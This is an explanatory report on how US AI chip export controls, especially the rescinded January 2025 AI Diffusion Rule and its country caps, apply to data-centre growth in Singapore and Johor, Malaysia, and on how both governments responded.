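# Singapore, Malaysia and the US AI chip rules: data centres, export caps and diversion to China

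## How Singapore and Malaysia became data-centre hubs under US chip controls

Singapore and Malaysia, neighbours in South-East Asia, both host many data centres, which are buildings full of computers that store data and run calculations for customers elsewhere. Singapore has long been a hub for this business, and Malaysia has joined it more recently. Malaysia's leading location is Johor, the state across a narrow strait from Singapore. Much of the new construction there serves artificial intelligence (AI), which needs chips whose export the United States controls.

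The US government has restricted the sale of AI chips to China since 2022 because it says they help China modernise its military. Singapore and Malaysia could still buy them, and American officials came to suspect that some of their chips ended up in China. In January 2025 the United States published a rule that would have capped how many chips each country could import, but never enforced it. Since 19 November 2026, another rule has required licences for AI chips going to either country.

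### AI chips and the reach of US export law

An AI chip is a processor powerful enough to train or run large AI models. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), and the ones discussed here come mainly from the American company Nvidia. Engineers first built GPUs for games and 3D graphics. GPUs also suit AI training because they handle many tasks at the same time, according to the law firm KWM's guide to the US rules.

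The US government ranks chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly the number of operations a chip performs per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. A chip that performs 300 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers has a TPP of 300 × 16 = 4,800, the main threshold in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The bureau (BIS) is the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls. A chip with a TPP of only 1,600 also falls under the strictest category if its "performance density", a measure of processing power relative to chip area, is 5.92 or more. BIS added the density test because a buyer could otherwise match one forbidden chip with several smaller permitted ones.

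A GPU needs an ordinary processor to feed it data, along with memory, power and cooling, and training a large model takes many GPUs that constantly exchange results over fast links. Manufacturers therefore build several GPUs into a server, a computer designed to fit in a rack, and data centres buy these servers. The controls cover both controlled chips and computers that contain them. Since 2023, BIS has also required exporters to write the control classification on the commercial invoice, partly so that companies abroad can recognise controlled items.

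US-origin items remain subject to US export rules wherever they are, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Reexports and exports from abroad*. Under BIS guidance, the rules also cover foreign-made goods bound for specified destinations if the goods are based on certain US technology or come from a plant that is itself a product of US technology. This coverage is important for AI chips because factories in Taiwan make most of Nvidia's.

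If a company in Singapore buys a server full of GPUs from an American seller, the shipment to Singapore is an export. Sending the server on to Johor, in Malaysia, is a re-export, which under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.14 Reexport* includes any actual shipment from one foreign country to another. If the server stays in Singapore but its user or use changes, that is an in-country transfer under the bureau's *§ 734.16 Transfer (in-country)*. Any of these steps may need a US licence, even when no American takes part.

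Whether a step needs a licence depends on the item, its destination, who will use it and for what. BIS tells exporters that the end user or end use can trigger a licence requirement even where the destination alone would not. For example, anyone who supplies controlled goods to a company on the Entity List, the US trade blacklist, generally needs a licence, whichever country the company is in. A seller who ships a server to Singapore without a licence is therefore relying on what the buyer has said about the final user. Sending the server to a different user or country is called diversion.

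If a sale needs a licence, the seller applies to BIS, which reviews the application with the Defense, Energy and State departments. BIS has 90 days to decide or refer the application to the President, according to GAO's *Advanced Semiconductor Export Controls*, a 2024 review by the audit office of the US Congress. Applications for China face a "presumption of denial", so the applicant must provide enough evidence to overturn it.

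All of these rules apply to items that are shipped or transferred, and a customer in Beijing who rents time on a GPU in Johor over the internet imports nothing. BIS was aware of this in 2023, when it asked cloud companies to comment on possible rules for remote access. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) still counted "third-party computing" among the options open to China.

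### The controls of 2022 and 2023

In October 2022, BIS began to require licences to export advanced AI chips, and computers containing them, to China. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which had a slower link between GPUs than the restricted A100 and H100 and so fell outside the rule. The link ran at 400 gigabytes per second instead of 600, according to the Congressional Research Service. BIS closed this gap in October 2023. It had also learned that Chinese companies were buying chips through foreign subsidiaries and using data centres outside China, so in the same rule it extended the licence requirement from China and Macau to a longer list of countries. The rule also covered certain sales anywhere in the world to companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in China. Singapore and Malaysia were not on the longer list. A Singaporean or Malaysian company could still buy Nvidia's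 best chips without a licence, while a Chinese company could not openly do so anywhere. This made third countries important, because a Chinese customer might get access to the chips there by renting them lawfully or by getting someone else to buy them.

### Singapore runs short of room

Singapore has regional headquarters, banks and one of the world's busiest ports, but very little land. Data centres used around 7% of its electricity in 2020, according to ITPro's *Why Singapore stopped building data centres*. In 2019 the government imposed a moratorium on new ones. It wanted time to work out how the industry could grow while the country moved towards net-zero emissions by 2050, according to *Powering Up to Go Green*, by the law firm Linklaters.

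Data-centre capacity remained scarce after the moratorium ended in 2022. In July 2023 the government awarded 80 megawatts (MW) of new capacity, the first in four years, divided among four applicants. Singapore already had more than 70 data centres with about 1,400 MW of capacity, according to Capacity Media's *Singapore to free up 300MW for data centres*. The new allocation was less than 6% of that. *Singapore lays the groundwork for smart data center growth*, from the trade publication DCD, calls it "a mere 80MW".

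A larger release followed in May 2024. The government promised at least 300 MW in the next few years and another 200 MW for operators that use green energy, an increase of more than a third, according to *Singapore to expand data centre capacity by at least one third*, from the state's Economic Development Board. Singapore still planned to allocate the capacity according to sustainability and economic value, so operators could not simply buy land and build.

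Johor, half an hour's drive from Singapore, offered cheaper land and a connection to Peninsular Malaysia's grid. A company could put its machines there and keep its office, lenders and shipping in Singapore. Investment records fit this pattern. In the third quarter of 2025, Singapore-based investors accounted for RM25.1 billion (ringgit) of the RM54.13 billion in digital investment that Malaysia's digital-economy agency approved, far ahead of the United States at RM6.4 billion and China at RM3.0 billion, according to The Star's *Malaysia secures RM54.13bil approved digital investments in 3Q25* (2025). "Singapore-based" refers only to the investing company's location, and a regional headquarters in Singapore may belong to an American or Chinese parent.

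The two governments have encouraged the traffic with a joint special economic zone in Johor. The zone accounted for 66.2% of the state's RM56 billion of approved investment in 2025, or about RM37 billion, according to The Vibes' *Nation charts strong 3rd quarter momentum*. That figure covers all industries, not just data centres.

Singapore's moratorium probably caused some of Malaysia's boom, but the timing suggests it did not cause all of it. In 2021, two years into the moratorium, Malaysia approved only RM1.25 billion of data-centre investment. The surge came later, when demand for AI computing took off and Singapore, though officially open to new data centres again, had little capacity to allocate. Singapore's limits seem to explain why the new data centres were built in Johor better than they explain why so many were built.

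### Malaysia's growth in money

The RM1.25 billion approved in 2021 was 0.4% of all the investment Malaysia approved that year. In the first half of 2026 the figure was RM95.8 billion, or 43.9%, Teoh (2026) reported in *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling* for The Straits Times of Singapore. That is about 77 times the amount for the whole of 2021. It is also nearly double the amount for the first half of 2025, which was RM50.3 billion according to Reuters' *From scale to purpose*, which reads like a sponsored article.

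The total for the first nine months of 2026 was RM123.5 billion (38.9 billion Singapore dollars) across 86 projects, or 35.2% of all approvals, according to *'Sudden chill amid a boom'* (Mustaffa, 2026). Subtracting the first-half figure leaves RM27.7 billion for the third quarter, compared with an average of almost RM48 billion in each of the previous two quarters. Approvals had therefore already slowed before the US rule of November and the fall in financing around it. One quarter is weak evidence of a trend, because a few very large projects can change the total substantially.

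These are approvals for spending that companies spread over several years, and some companies never build. The same caution applies to the figure of nearly US$100 billion since 2021 in CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026).

The American investors include Oracle, Amazon and Google, which plans to spend US$15 billion in Malaysia, according to The Straits Times' *Data centres to double Malaysian electricity demand by 2050* (2026). Chinese companies are present in both countries. In Singapore, the Chinese data-centre operator GDS won part of the 80 MW awarded in 2023, as did ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, in a joint bid with the operator AirTrunk. The other winners that year were the American companies Microsoft and Equinix. For Malaysia, the clearest national totals cover all industries, not just data centres. The United States was the largest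 foreign investor in the first nine months of 2026, with about RM60 billion, followed by China and Singapore with around RM38 billion each, Mustaffa reported.

### Malaysia's growth in power

Data-centre capacity is usually measured in electrical power, and the figures for Malaysia differ by a factor of almost 17 depending on what the speaker is counting. The lowest, about 1.4 GW, is the capacity in operation, and is roughly what Singapore had in 2024. The highest comes from Johari Ghani, Malaysia's investment, trade and industry minister, who told reporters on 4 November 2026 that the country had 117 data centres with a combined maximum demand of about 23.5 GW. The Star's *12.3GW energy capacity approved for data centres as of August, Parliament told* (2026) reports two more official figures between these, which Fadillah Yusof gave to Parliament in October.

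| Figure | What it counts | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| About 1.4 GW | Capacity in operation, November 2026 | Teoh |
| 8.39 GW | Highest demand expected from the sector by 2030 | The Star |
| 12.3 GW | Electricity supply approved for data-centre projects by August 2026 | The Star |
| About 23.5 GW | Maximum demand of the 117 data centres in the minister's count | Mustaffa |

The minister's figure of 23.5 GW makes sense only as the power the 117 approved projects would draw if companies completed all of them and ran them at full capacity. Data centres already running cannot be using that much, because Malaysia's energy ministry puts the whole country's electricity demand at 22.5 GW in 2027. The government does not expect all the projects to be completed and run at full capacity. It forecasts that data centres will account for 21% of power use in 2050, when national demand should reach 49.8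 GW. Applied to that demand, the share comes to a little over 10 GW, less than half the minister's figure.

Operators have a reason to ask for more power than they will soon need. A former manager of a Malaysian project told Mustaffa that companies sign for large amounts of electricity early to lock in the price. The manager said the profit from having the power when demand arrives can exceed the penalty for leaving it unused.

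Even the data centres already running strain Malaysia's power system. They took a record 9.3% of the country's electricity in the second week of August 2026, a hot month, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysian data centres guzzle more power as temperatures soar* (2026), and officials say the government must fill a nine-gigawatt gap in gas-fired capacity by 2032. The pressure is greatest in Johor. The research firm BMI expects the state's new data centres to need about 30 terawatt-hours a year by 2031, according to Xinhua's *Malaysia data center boom to strain electricity supply* (2026). That is an average of about 3.4 GW and 18% of the peninsula's supply, up from 6% in 2026. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie thinks data centres could make up about 40% of Johor's electricity demand by 2035, according to Hsiao's *Johor's power grid faces mounting strain as data centre pipeline expands* (2026).

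Johor's advantage over Singapore is limited. BMI considers substations and transmission lines a tighter constraint than power stations, because large grid projects take five to ten years, longer than it takes to build a data centre. Malaysia has responded by requiring new operators to show that they have their own power and water before they connect to the grid, but it does not require a licence to import AI chips.

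## What the January 2025 rule would have allowed a Tier 2 country

A week before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule. It required a US licence to ship AI chips to any country, with exceptions and quotas that made the requirement light for some buyers and prohibitive for others. A company in Malaysia or Singapore could have bought a few hundred of the newest chips each year with little more than paperwork. To buy tens of thousands, it would have needed US government approval, which would have depended largely on where its parent company was based.

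### Three groups of countries

BIS sorted the world into three groups, which lawyers and analysts called tiers. Tier 1 was the United States and 18 partners: Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Taiwan. Companies based there, with parents also based there, could keep buying chips without a licence once they certified that they would not pass them on. Tier 3 was China, Macau and the other countries under a US arms embargo, where BIS kept its existing near-ban. Tier 2 was everywhere else, about 150 countries according to Brookings' *The new AI diffusion export control rule will undermine US AI leadership*. Singapore and Malaysia were in Tier 2, along with India, Israel, Switzerland, Poland and Yemen.

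To qualify for Tier 1, a country needed government measures to stop the diversion of advanced technology, and companies that were likely to use advanced AI in ways that served interests shared with the United States. BIS published no assessment of individual countries and did not name Singapore or Malaysia in its reasons. Their place in Tier 2 suggests that BIS thought each failed to meet at least one of these conditions, but BIS did not say which.

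BIS discussed diversion in general terms. It argued that any export of advanced AI models, or of the means to make them, raised the risk of theft or diversion, even when the buyer was a vetted company in an allied country. As in 2023, it cited public reports of Chinese companies buying chips through foreign subsidiaries. A worldwide licence requirement would let BIS examine suspicious sales before the chips left and know where large numbers of them were.

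Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025), in *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls*, an analysis from the chip and data-centre research firm SemiAnalysis, noted that Singapore was in the same tier as Yemen even though it may buy American F-35 fighters. They took this as a sign of how firmly Washington believed that smugglers were moving GPUs through Singapore to China. They may be right about what Washington believed, but the tier is weak evidence for it, because Tier 2 was a residual category that also included Switzerland and Poland.

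Preventing diversion was also only part of the rule's purpose. BIS wanted to keep the largest clusters of chips, which can train the most advanced AI models, in Tier 1. Its earlier controls dealt with even small numbers of chips reaching China, while this rule dealt with large numbers going almost anywhere else. BIS intended the limits to let Tier 2 countries develop any model short of the most advanced. A smuggler can profit from far fewer chips than that would take, so a cap on national totals was an imprecise way to prevent smuggling. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, takes a more favourable view, arguing that with fewer surplus chips in circulation, fewer could reach China.

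### The country cap

A Tier 2 buyer that qualified for no exception would have needed an ordinary licence from BIS. BIS would have reviewed applications under a presumption of approval until the country reached its cap, and under a policy of denial after that. Every Tier 2 country had the same cap of 790 million TPP for the three years from 2025 to 2027, so Singapore's allowance was as large as India's.

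Converting the cap into chips takes two steps. Nvidia advertises 1,978.9 trillion operations a second for its H100 chip on 8-bit numbers, so Patel and colleagues calculate its TPP as 1,978.9 × 8, or about 15,831. Then:

790,000,000 ÷ 15,831 ≈ 49,900 H100s

The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) rounds this to 50,000. At the prices CSIS used, that many H100s would have cost about US$1.25 billion. TPP is based on a chip's advertised speed, which Patel and colleagues say an H100 cannot reach in practice.

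The H100 was already ageing when BIS wrote the rule. CSIS's conversions imply a TPP of 36,000 for Nvidia's newer B200 and 60,000 for the GB300, which gives:

790,000,000 ÷ 36,000 ≈ 21,900 B200s

790,000,000 ÷ 60,000 ≈ 13,200 GB300s

One cloud company could have used up a country's three-year allowance with a single cluster of 13,000 GB300s. Patel and colleagues estimate that such a cluster would cost around US$1 billion, which is not a large project by the industry's standards.

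As chips became more powerful, the cap would have allowed fewer of them but the same total computing power. For example, 13,200 GB300s have the same rated computing power as 49,900 H100s. CSIS presents this as a shrinking allowance and estimates that the cap would have allowed fewer than 6,400 chips of the standard it expected in 2027. Tier 2 countries would have fallen behind the United States, where total computing power could keep growing. They would also have filled fewer data centres, because newer chips do more computing per watt. This matters in Johor, where data-centre companies sell space and electricity.

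BIS planned to publish a running total for each country, based on the computing power it had licensed since the start of 2025. Chips in place before then did not count. The binding text makes the count cumulative, although BIS's explanation of the rule described it as one for "a given calendar year". An annual count would have made the cap far more generous. Under the binding text, a country that used its whole cap in 2025 would have received no more ordinary licences until 2028, unless BIS changed the rule or some of the licensed chips left service.

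Companies could not easily have reserved a share of a country's allowance in advance, because each application would have needed a firm purchase order and a licence would generally have lasted one year. CSIS expected a race for the allowance in which governments, rather than individual companies, would decide who got the chips.

### Small orders and other exceptions

Each buyer could also receive up to 26,900,000 TPP a year (about 1,700 H100s or 450 GB300s) without a licence, and none of it counted against the country cap. The White House said the overwhelming majority of chip orders were this small, with many coming from universities, hospitals and research organisations.

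The rule required the seller to ship directly to the buyer, not through a distributor. The buyer had to certify that it was within its annual limit, and the seller had to send the certificate to BIS within 30 days. Subsidiaries of one parent shared a single allowance, and companies with a Chinese parent had none. The seller had to notify BIS before any shipment of 3,200,000 TPP or more, about 200 H100s, according to *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors*, by the law firm Hogan Lovells.

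BIS did not limit how many buyers in one country could use this exception. Thirty unrelated companies taking their full allowance would have received 30 × 26,900,000 = 807,000,000 TPP in one year, more than the country cap for all three years. Patel and colleagues call the exception a loophole. They thought many smugglers already dealt in small quantities and would continue, using shell companies to stay under each buyer's limit. The certificates would at least have given investigators names and quantities to check in Singapore and Malaysia, where such sales had needed no licence.

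Some chips were outside the caps. Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip, fell below the performance threshold, as Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs Loaded Assumptions in US AI Policy* (2025) points out. The caps also excluded powerful gaming cards that the maker had not designed or marketed for data centres. BIS exempted chips that a private company was developing, manufacturing or storing before delivery to a customer elsewhere, provided the customer was not Chinese. A server factory in Malaysia or a warehouse in Singapore could have used this exemption, but it would have had to record the number of chips entering and leaving and update those records at least every six months.

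### Companies approved in advance

Validated end users, which BIS approves in advance so that sellers need no licence for each shipment, had much higher limits. BIS had opened this status to data centres in October 2024, and the January 2025 rule divided it into national and universal versions. Chips bought under either did not count against the country cap.

A national validated end user received approval for one country at a time. Its limit would have risen every quarter, from 633,000,000 TPP in early 2025 to 5,064,000,000 in 2027. By the second quarter of 2025, when companies were due to start complying, the limit was 949,500,000, already more than a country's three-year cap. From spring 2026 until early 2027, it would have risen each quarter by 791,250,000, slightly more than that cap. Several such companies could operate in the same country, each with its own limit. BIS said it had set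 these limits about 12 months, or one generation, behind the clusters needed to train the most advanced models.

An applicant had to meet a demanding US government security standard, have no ties to the Chinese military and show that it did not depend on advanced chips or networking equipment from Chinese companies. It also had to report significant Chinese shareholders, give BIS a list of its customers and explain how it could verify that its chips were still in the approved country, for example by timing signals to nearby secure servers. CSIS thought meeting these conditions would be routine for large American cloud companies and much harder for local ones, many of which had installed cheaper Chinese networking equipment.

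Under the rule's guidelines for validated end users, a company from a Tier 2 country was also eligible only if its government had an arrangement with the United States. Another passage is less strict, providing only that BIS may seek government assurances before granting the status. On the stricter reading, no Malaysian company could have become a national validated end user until Malaysia had signed such an arrangement.

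Universal status was for companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Tier 1. One approval covered data centres in every country outside Tier 3, with no fixed limit in TPP. BIS limited instead the share of a company's total AI computing power, including that of its parent and subsidiaries, that it could place abroad:

- at most 25% outside Tier 1;
- at most 7% in any one country outside Tier 1;
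- for American companies, at most 50% outside the United States.

The limit in TPP therefore depended on how much computing power the company owned. A company with the equivalent of a million H100s, or 15.8 billion TPP, could have placed 7% of it in Malaysia, about 1.1 billion TPP or 70,000 H100s. That is well above Malaysia's own cap. A company with a tenth as much could have placed only 7,000 H100s there. This is why Brookings complained that the rule would create an artificial scarcity and then let a few American companies ration the chips. Patel and colleagues call the result regulatory capture by Microsoft, Amazon and Google.

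### The offer to governments

BIS also offered to raise the country cap to as much as double, or 1.58 billion TPP, for governments that gave Washington assurances about protecting the chips. The White House described arrangements that would align a country's export controls, clean energy and technology security with those of the United States. The list of countries with a higher cap was empty when BIS published the rule. A company that wanted more chips than the cap allowed could name officials in its own government for US agencies to contact.

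Doubling the cap was probably the smaller reward for signing. If national validated status also required a signature, signing would have let each approved Malaysian or Singaporean company buy more than three times the doubled cap by 2027. The table compares the limits.

| Route | Limit in TPP | In H100s | In GB300s | Counts against country cap? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small orders, per buyer per year | 26,900,000 | 1,700 | 450 | No |
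| Ordinary licences, whole country, 2025–27 | 790,000,000 | 49,900 | 13,200 | Yes |
| Ordinary licences with a government arrangement | up to 1,580,000,000 | 99,800 | 26,300 | Yes |
| National validated end user, end of 2025 | 1,582,500,000 | 100,000 | 26,400 | No |
| National validated end user, end of 2026 | 4,272,750,000 | 269,900 | 71,200 | No |
| National validated end user, 2027 | 5,064,000,000 | 319,900 | 84,400 | No |
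| Universal validated end user | 7% of the company's total in one country | Varies | Varies | No |

### A 100 MW campus in Johor

Suppose a developer builds a campus in Johor with 100 MW of power for computers, not counting cooling. CSIS reports that Malaysia's newest data halls can supply up to 130 kW to each rack. If a rack drawing that much holds 72 GB300s, the campus has room for 100,000 ÷ 130 ≈ 769 racks, or about 55,400 chips. At 60,000 TPP each, the chips would total about 3.3 billion TPP, more than four times Malaysia's cap. If one company took every ordinary licence available for the whole country, it could fill only about 24 MW of the campus.

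The cap would have covered more megawatts of H100s, roughly 70 MW if each chip needs about 1.4 kilowatts including its share of the server. These power figures are rough and depend on server design, but they show how a limit set in computing power becomes tighter for a business that plans in megawatts.

The company that owns the chips, which may not own the building, applies for validated status under the rules of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). The bureau's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* adds that an applicant that cannot vouch for every requirement itself must identify the other companies involved, and may need written assurances from them. If a separate company operates the chips, it needs validated status too. A data centre's prospects could therefore have depended heavily on its tenant.

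**An American cloud company** would have used universal status. To keep 3.3 billion TPP within 7% of its total, it would have had to own about 47 billion TPP worldwide, the equivalent of 3 million H100s. Any other chips it had in Malaysia would have counted towards the same 7%. It would also have had to notify BIS 180 days before the first chips went to the new site. Patel and colleagues calculated that Microsoft's planned investments in Malaysia would put it at the limit and that Oracle's would put it far over. Oracle planned to spend US$6.5 billion there, according to CSIS. Oracle could have built more in Tier 1 countries to bring the share down, or applied for national status in Malaysia, which was also open to American companies.

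The rule is less clear about whether the cap applies to an American company with neither status. One paragraph gives companies with a Tier 1 parent a presumption of approval and mentions no cap, but the next applies the cap to any application for chips going to a Tier 2 country. In its published answers, BIS counts all licensed chips against the host country's cap unless the company is a validated end user, which suggests that the cap applies.

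**A Malaysian company** could have started without a licence, but only with about 450 GB300s a year, enough to fill about six racks. With ordinary licences it could have reached 24 MW at most, and only if nobody else in Malaysia had used the cap first. It would have needed national validated status to fill the whole campus. Even then, it would have had to fill the halls in stages, because the quarterly limit would not have reached 3.3 billion TPP until the third quarter of 2026. YTL, a conglomerate that had a US$4.3 billion partnership with Nvidia to build computing facilities in Malaysia, is the kind of company that would have faced these limits.

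**A Chinese-owned operator** would have had no practical way to buy the chips. It could not have used the small-order exception or become a validated end user, and BIS would have presumed denial of any licence application. This changed little, because companies with a Chinese parent had needed a licence for such chips everywhere since October 2023. A Chinese-owned landlord could still have rented space to an American tenant, though the tenant might have had to explain the landlord's role to BIS.

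The rule would also have restricted some rentals of computing power. CSIS expected ByteDance, which already rented heavily in Malaysia, to lease 628 MW of data-centre capacity there by 2027. Under the rule, validated end users could not let a company from outside Tier 1 use their chips for a training run of 10²⁶ operations or more, unless BIS agreed or an exemption for less capable or openly published models applied. They could still rent out computing power for running finished models. A Chinese company could therefore have lost access to the largest training jobs but kept much of its everyday use.

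### Who would have felt the cap

CSIS, using SemiAnalysis's data, projected that Malaysia would have about 3.5 GW of data-centre capacity by 2027 and that nearly half of it would suit the most advanced Nvidia chips. The cap allowed 24 MW of GB300s, which is 1.4% of half that capacity (1,750 MW). The projection looks high now, since Malaysia had only about 1.4 GW in operation in November 2026. If half of that smaller figure were for advanced chips, the cap would still cover only 3.4% of that half, and doubling the cap would bring it to less than 7%.

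The cap would therefore mainly have affected who owned the chips. Large American cloud companies could have kept expanding in Malaysia up to 7% of their totals. The cap would rarely have affected universities and small companies. Independent cloud companies buying thousands of chips would have had to compete for the allowance or seek national status, and landlords who had built for them would have looked for American tenants instead. CSIS thought many landlords would have little choice, because they had borrowed heavily and had to make loan payments whether or not their racks were full. Landlords could not easily have earned as much from older chips in halls built for the newest ones.

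Patel and colleagues doubted that the rule would much reduce the total number of chips sold worldwide, since American companies could build at home or take over projects abroad. If so, the rule would mostly have hurt particular countries and companies. CSIS thought Malaysia was likely to be hurt most. That seems right, because Malaysia's data centre plans were large and many of them depended on Chinese customers or on Oracle.

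Singapore had less to lose at home, where shortages of land and power already held back construction. But the rule would have restricted its companies abroad, because Tier 1's exemption covered only companies whose ultimate parent was in Tier 1. A Singaporean company that wanted more than a small order of chips for a data centre in Japan or Australia would have needed a US licence or national validated status there.

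### The deadline of 15 May 2025

The rule took effect on 13 January 2025, but BIS gave companies until 15 May to comply. Validated end users had until 15 January 2026 to meet some of the security standards. Shipments on their way on 15 May could arrive under the old terms until 16 June. KWM reported a surge of orders as companies tried to move chips in time.

Planning for the caps was reasonable that spring. CSIS thought the Trump administration was more likely than not to embrace the rule and expand it, and KWM thought the controls were unlikely to loosen. On 13 May, two days before the deadline, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025). Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, had told its enforcement officials not to enforce the rule. BIS said the requirements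 would have stifled American innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". It promised a replacement, and on the same day issued guidance to companies on protecting their supply chains against diversion.

Kirkland & Ellis' *BIS Rescission of the Biden Administration’s AI Diffusion Framework* (2025) describes the announcement as the start of a rescission that BIS still had to formalise in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal. The caps stayed in the regulations, unenforced, until the November 2026 rule removed most of the framework. In the meantime, Malaysian and Singaporean companies could generally keep buying chips as before.

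## How Singapore and Malaysia answered the caps in early 2025

Both countries faced the prospect of caps for four months, from 13 January 2025 until BIS dropped them on 13 May. Neither government publicly attacked the rule. Singapore's ministers told Parliament that most local demand for AI chips came from American cloud companies, whose purchases could fall outside the country cap, but did not disclose their negotiating aims. Malaysia's ministers said existing data centres were safe, admitted that new AI data centres might have trouble, and offered to show the US government where the chips went.

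### Singapore's replies of 18 February

Singapore gave its fullest answer in Parliament on 18 February, when Tan See Leng, the second minister for trade and industry, replied to questions from several members. In his prepared statement, the Ministry of Trade and Industry's *Oral reply to PQs on Singapore’s approach to export controls* (2025), Tan said he expected little harm to Singapore's chip factories, because the US controls cover a narrow set of advanced chips and the factories make older designs for appliances, cars and industrial equipment. The rule posed a bigger problem for chip buyers, because it would limit Singapore's access to the H100 and similar chips. Tan added that the Trump administration had not settled the details, and that the US government had not said what a country must do to change tier.

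Jamus Lim, an opposition member, had asked whether Singapore was trying to get into Tier 1. Tan described a more modest aim, "adequate access" to AI computing for local and foreign companies in Singapore. Vivian Balakrishnan, the foreign minister, said Singapore was "in good company" in Tier 2 and that the rule was still open to comment, according to the Singapore Ministry of Trade and Industry's *Transcript of Second Minister for Trade and Industry Dr Tan See Leng* (2025). He declined to say how many chips Singapore needed or whether the cap constrained it, because answering could weaken its negotiating position.

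Tan gave more detail on how companies would get their chips. He said most of the industry's demand for advanced chips came from American companies such as Meta, Amazon and Google. The government would work with them on becoming universal validated end users, and would support local companies that applied for national status. He said chips bought under either status would not count against the country cap. He did not mention that an American company could place only 7% of its AI computing power in Singapore, or that a local company might need its government to sign an arrangement with Washington first.

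The ministers' exchange with Lim contains enough figures for a rough estimate of how tight the cap would have been. Tan said that goods physically delivered to Singapore made up less than 1% of Nvidia's revenue in the third quarter of 2024. Lim put Nvidia's revenue at US$91 billion over nine months, or about US$30 billion a quarter, so Singapore was receiving at most about US$300 million of Nvidia products each quarter. CSIS's price for a full cap's worth of H100s works out at US$25,000 each, which gives:

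US$300 million ÷ US$25,000 = 12,000 H100s a quarter

At that rate Singapore would have used up its three-year cap in a little over a year. But if American cloud companies with universal status made more than half of the purchases, the remaining purchases would have taken at least two years to reach the cap, and small orders would not have counted towards it. The cap looks tolerable for Singapore as it was in early 2025, but it would have been a real obstacle for a local company planning a large cluster.

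The ministers also promised to act against companies that used Singapore to evade other countries' export controls. Singapore's Ministry of Trade and Industry had taken this line since 1 February, when it issued its *Press Statement on Whether DeepSeek Gained Access to US Export-Controlled Chips* (2025). DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had released an AI model rivalling American ones on 20 January, which set off an argument in Washington about where its chips came from. On 4 April the ministry and Singapore's customs authority advised companies to screen their customers and end users, according to a client alert from the law firm WilmerHale, *The United States and Singapore Signal More Robust Export Control Enforcement* (2025). The ministry also said it would consider measures to keep chips available to Singapore-based companies once Washington began enforcing new controls.

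Balakrishnan did not want any of this to look like taking sides. He told Parliament that a small trading state had to "say the same thing in Beijing and Washington".

### Malaysia's answers from January to May

Malaysian ministers' tone changed over several months. On 16 January Liew Chin Tong, the deputy minister at the Ministry of Investment, Trade and Industry (MITI), said the rule would not affect existing data centres. The government would wait and see about future ones while talking to the industry and the incoming Trump administration, according to Bernama's *US AI chip export restrictions will not impact Malaysia’s existing data centres* (2025). Liew was right about existing sites as they stood, because chips already in place did not count towards the cap. But an operator that wanted to add or replace chips would still have needed a way to buy them.

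His minister, Tengku Zafrul Aziz, seemed more worried about tariffs. He told Bloomberg just before Trump's inauguration, in an interview carried by The Edge Malaysia, that a trade war could weaken demand for Malaysian chips. He also said Malaysian companies needed to be able to serve both the United States and China, and that Malaysia would try to be transparent with Washington, for example by showing where imported GPUs were in use. BIS had sought much the same information through its worldwide licence requirement.

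Liew told Parliament on 19 February that data centres handling transactions, e-commerce, media and storage would carry on as before, but that Malaysia might face challenges in developing AI data centres. The Star headlined its report *US AI chip export restrictions will not disrupt data centres* (2025), while Bernama's headline was *Malaysia’s AI Data Centre Development To Be Impacted By Recent US Restrictions*. Bernama's was closer to what mattered, because so much of the planned construction was for AI. Liew credited the government's National Semiconductor Strategy with softening the effect, but that strategy was a plan to develop Malaysia's own chip industry and could not have supplied Nvidia GPUs.

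He also said that Malaysia would negotiate, and he encouraged American companies operating there to give Washington their views. That was sensible advice, because BIS was taking comments until 15 May and some of those companies had as much to lose as Malaysia did.

The digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, had told Parliament a day earlier that Malaysia had attracted RM114.7 billion of data-centre investment. On 7 February Tengku Zafrul rejected the allegation that Malaysia was a transit point for Nvidia chips, citing the Strategic Trade Act, Malaysia's law on exports of strategic goods, according to Scoop's *Malaysia not involved in alleged Nvidia AI chip smuggling to China* (2025). Six weeks later, after American suspicions about smuggling had grown, he told the Financial Times that Washington wanted Malaysia to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips, to be sure that servers reached their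 intended data centres and did not "suddenly move to another ship", as The Star's *Malaysia to tighten semiconductor regulations, monitor chip movements* (2025) quotes him. The digital ministry contributed mainly through a task force, which Fortune (2025) reported that Gobind and Tengku Zafrul had formed to tighten the rules around data centres.

On 8 May, when news broke that the Trump administration planned to overturn the rule, MITI welcomed the review and said it supported secure access to technology for "responsible nations", according to Bernama's *MITI Welcomes Washington’s Review Of AI Chip Export Rules* (2025). Free Malaysia Today's *US move to lift AI chip export curbs ‘good news’ for Malaysia* (2025) reports that Tengku Zafrul called the plan "good news" for the semiconductor industry. Malaysia had reason to avoid a dispute over chips at the time, because his officials had begun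 talks with Washington that week over a 24% tariff on Malaysian goods, and he was due to meet the US trade representative a few days later.

### What the market expected and what followed

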